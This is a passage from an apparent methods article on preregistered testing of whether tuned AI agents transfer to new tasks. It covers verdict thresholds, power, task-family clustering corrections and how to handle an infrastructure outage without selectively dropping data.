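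Near misses need the same treatment. Each agent has 480 trials, so 25 extra successes are a gain of 5.2 points. That is above the 5-point threshold, but the interval runs from −0.1 to 10.5, so the verdict is "inconclusive". With 26 extra successes it would be "transfer". Under any cutoff, one success can change the verdict, so the plan sets the cutoff in advance. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) states the principle as "Unresolved is a verdict" and forbids rounding a bound up to the threshold it missed.

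Some registered rules don't separate weak evidence from failure. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), a study of fast decision-making programs, used a rule that gave a verdict of "failure" whenever the lower end of the interval was zero or less. Under that rule, +3 and −1 would both be failures, although only −1 rules out a worthwhile gain. Before using any analysis script on the results, the researchers ran it on known positive and negative cases, a precaution worth copying.

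### How often each verdict would occur

Before running any trials, the team can calculate how the decision rule would perform. With a half-width of 5.3 points, the result is "transfer" if the estimate exceeds 5.3 points and "no worthwhile transfer" if it falls below −0.3.

| True gain | Transfer | No worthwhile transfer | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 46% | 52% |
| 3 | 20% | 11% | 69% |
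| 5 | 46% | 2.5% | 52% |
| 8 | 84% | 0.1% | 16% |

An agent with a true gain of 8 points passes about 84% of the time, but an agent with a true gain of 5 points, which the team has called worthwhile, passes only about 46% of the time. If tuning had no effect, the test would be inconclusive more than half the time.

To fix this, the team would need a half-width of about 2.5 points, because an interval that narrow can't include both zero and 5. More trials on the same tasks wouldn't be enough. With unlimited trials on 120 tasks, the half-width would still be 2.7. It would take about 340 tasks with eight trials each:

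√( (2 × 0.13 / 8 + 0.15²) / 340 ) × 1.96 = 0.025

That is 5,440 trials for the two agents, nearly six times as many as planned. A tuned agent with no true gain would then get "no worthwhile transfer" about 98% of the time, and one with a true gain of 8 points would pass 99% of the time. An agent with a true gain of exactly 5 points would still pass only half the time.

### When tasks in a family rise and fall together

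These calculations treat the 120 tasks as independent. But if the tuned agent has learned a better way to handle exchanges, say, it will probably improve on most of the ten exchange tasks at once. Suppose the measured gains on two tasks in the same family have a correlation of 0.05. The design effect is

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45

The standard error grows by the square root of 1.45, from 2.7 to 3.25 points, and the half-width grows to 6.4.

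That is enough to change a verdict. With an estimate of +5.5, treating tasks as independent gives an interval of 0.2 to 10.8 and a verdict of "transfer", while allowing for task families gives an interval of −0.9 to 11.9 and a verdict of "inconclusive". A team can easily defend either calculation to a casual reader, so if it hasn't registered one, it can pick the verdict it prefers.

This happened in a real registered test. Lee compared an analytics agent built around a small model with a larger model prompted directly, on 80 tasks from ten families. The registered method resampled tasks and gave a gain of 23.7 points, with an interval from 11.2 to 37.5. Resampling families gave an interval from −12.5 to 56.2. Lee kept the registered verdict, "outperforms", but reported both intervals and said that the effect size was poorly determined. That was the right way to handle the problem at that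 stage, but it would have been better to register the family method from the start.

The widening in Lee's study implies a correlation of very roughly 0.8, far above 0.05, probably because the tasks in each family came from one template. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of visual programming tasks, shows how much the widening can vary. On 36 web tasks, GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 14.8 points, with an interval of 3.7 to 25.9 when tasks were resampled and −1.3 to 33.3 when the nine families were resampled. On 29 game tasks, the lead was 29.9 points, and the interval widened less, from 17.2 to 43.7 when tasks were resampled to 15.3 to 47.2 when the 12 source games were resampled.

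#### Rewriting the interval line

"Resample families" would be too vague an instruction, because the usual methods become unreliable when there are few families. Medical researchers have the same problem when they assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023) recommends a small-sample correction for trials with fewer than about 40 such groups. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* lists several competing corrections, so the plan has to name one.

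When the families are equal in size, a simple method is to average the paired differences within each family and treat the 12 averages as the data. An interval from 12 numbers uses a multiplier of 2.20 instead of 1.96, to allow for the uncertainty in their spread. The table gives the interval's expected half-width in points.

| Correlation within families | Multiplier of 1.96 | Multiplier of 2.20 |
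|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| 0.05 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| 0.2 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 12.4 | 13.9 |

The team replaces the draft line with this one before registering the plan: "Average the paired differences within each family. The 95% interval is the mean of the 12 family averages plus or minus 2.20 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from those averages."

At a correlation of 0.05, an estimate of +8 still gives "transfer", with an interval from 0.8 to 15.2, but an estimate of −1 becomes inconclusive because its interval now reaches 6.2. The chance that a true gain of 8 points passes falls from 84% to about 60%, and the minimum detectable effect rises to about 10 points. Few tuned agents gain that much on new tasks. Lin and colleagues tested frozen playbooks (written procedures added to an agent's prompt) in 135 combinations of source, model and customer-service domain, and only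 one gain, of 9.7 points, survived a Holm correction.

Adding families would help more than enlarging them. Hemming and Taljaard give the same advice for medical trials. Spreading the same 120 tasks over 24 families of five would reduce the half-width from 7.2 to 6.1 without adding trials, and a true gain of 8 would pass about 73% of the time. If the shop has only 12 new families of request, the team has to accept the wider interval or wait for more families.

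### An outage in one family

Suppose the team registers the plan with 12 families and starts the run. Near the end, the simulated courier service goes down, and one family, about damaged parcels, depends on it. After two reruns, only five of that family's ten tasks are complete, which is below the floor of eight.

Such faults are common. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of the Terminal-Bench command-line benchmark, excluded infrastructure failures that made up about 27% of trials. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents that speed up programs, had 768 scored runs and another 215 that ended in failures of the model provider's interface.

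The tuned agent's gains in the other 11 families are 25, 20, 17.5, 15, 12.5, 10, 7.5, 5, 0, −2.5 and −10 points. On the five complete parcel tasks, it succeeded in 9 of 20 trials and the untuned agent in 12 of 20, a loss of 15 points. The plan forbids looking at these figures yet, but anyone who did would be tempted to drop the parcel family, with its incomplete data as a plausible excuse.

| Response | Estimated gain | 95% interval | Verdict |
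|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the family | 9.1 | 2.1 to 16.1 | Transfer |
| Use only its five complete tasks | 7.1 | −0.6 to 14.8 | Inconclusive |
| Count its missing trials as failures for both agents | 7.7 | 0.7 to 14.7 | Transfer |
| Finish the interrupted trials, as registered | 6.7 | −1.6 to 14.9 | Inconclusive |

The last row assumes that the courier service returns within 14 days and that the tuned agent succeeds in 8 of the 20 remaining trials, against 13 of 20 for the untuned agent. The tuned agent's loss in the whole family is then 20 points.

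Dropping the family would leave the estimate unbiased if the plan had required the team to drop any family hit by an outage, whatever its results, and the outage had nothing to do with the agents. But a team that is free to choose will overstate the gain if it drops the family when the tuned agent is losing and finishes the trials when it is winning. *Accelerate Bench* determined which runs counted using only their finish times and status, not their scores.

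Counting missing trials as failures helps the tuned agent here, even though the rule seems cautious. Adding 20 failures to each side cuts the measured loss in the parcel family from 15 points to 7.5. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, used the same rule in its paired comparison, but only 11 of 2,073 planned runs across its additional experiments had no score, so the rule could hardly affect its results.

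If the courier service never returns, the verdict is "insufficient data", but the team can still report how far the missing trials could have moved the result. When a trial still has no score after its rerun, *AGIBenchmark* (2026) reports two bounds, one counting the trial as a failure and the other as a success. For a comparison between two agents, the extremes come from counting all of one agent's missing trials as successes and all of the other's as failures. The estimated gain would then be anywhere from 3.5 to 11.9 points, and the verdict either "inconclusive" or "transfer". Bounds are more useful when few outcomes are missing. In *The Organization of Inference*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) had one missing outcome out of 1,200 in an experiment on planning by software agents, and all their results held whichever way they scored it.

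The team also keeps the interrupted trials and publishes them. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), a preregistered benchmark of models playing a strategy game, goes further by rerunning any failed batch from the beginning and reporting both runs. Most agent research discloses much less. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular repositories for training and testing agents and found none that reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs beside the main score. Under the publication line, the shop's report would state that an outage interrupted 40 of the 960 planned trials, all in one family, and that the team finished them before calculating the gain. It would also disclose any early look at the scores.
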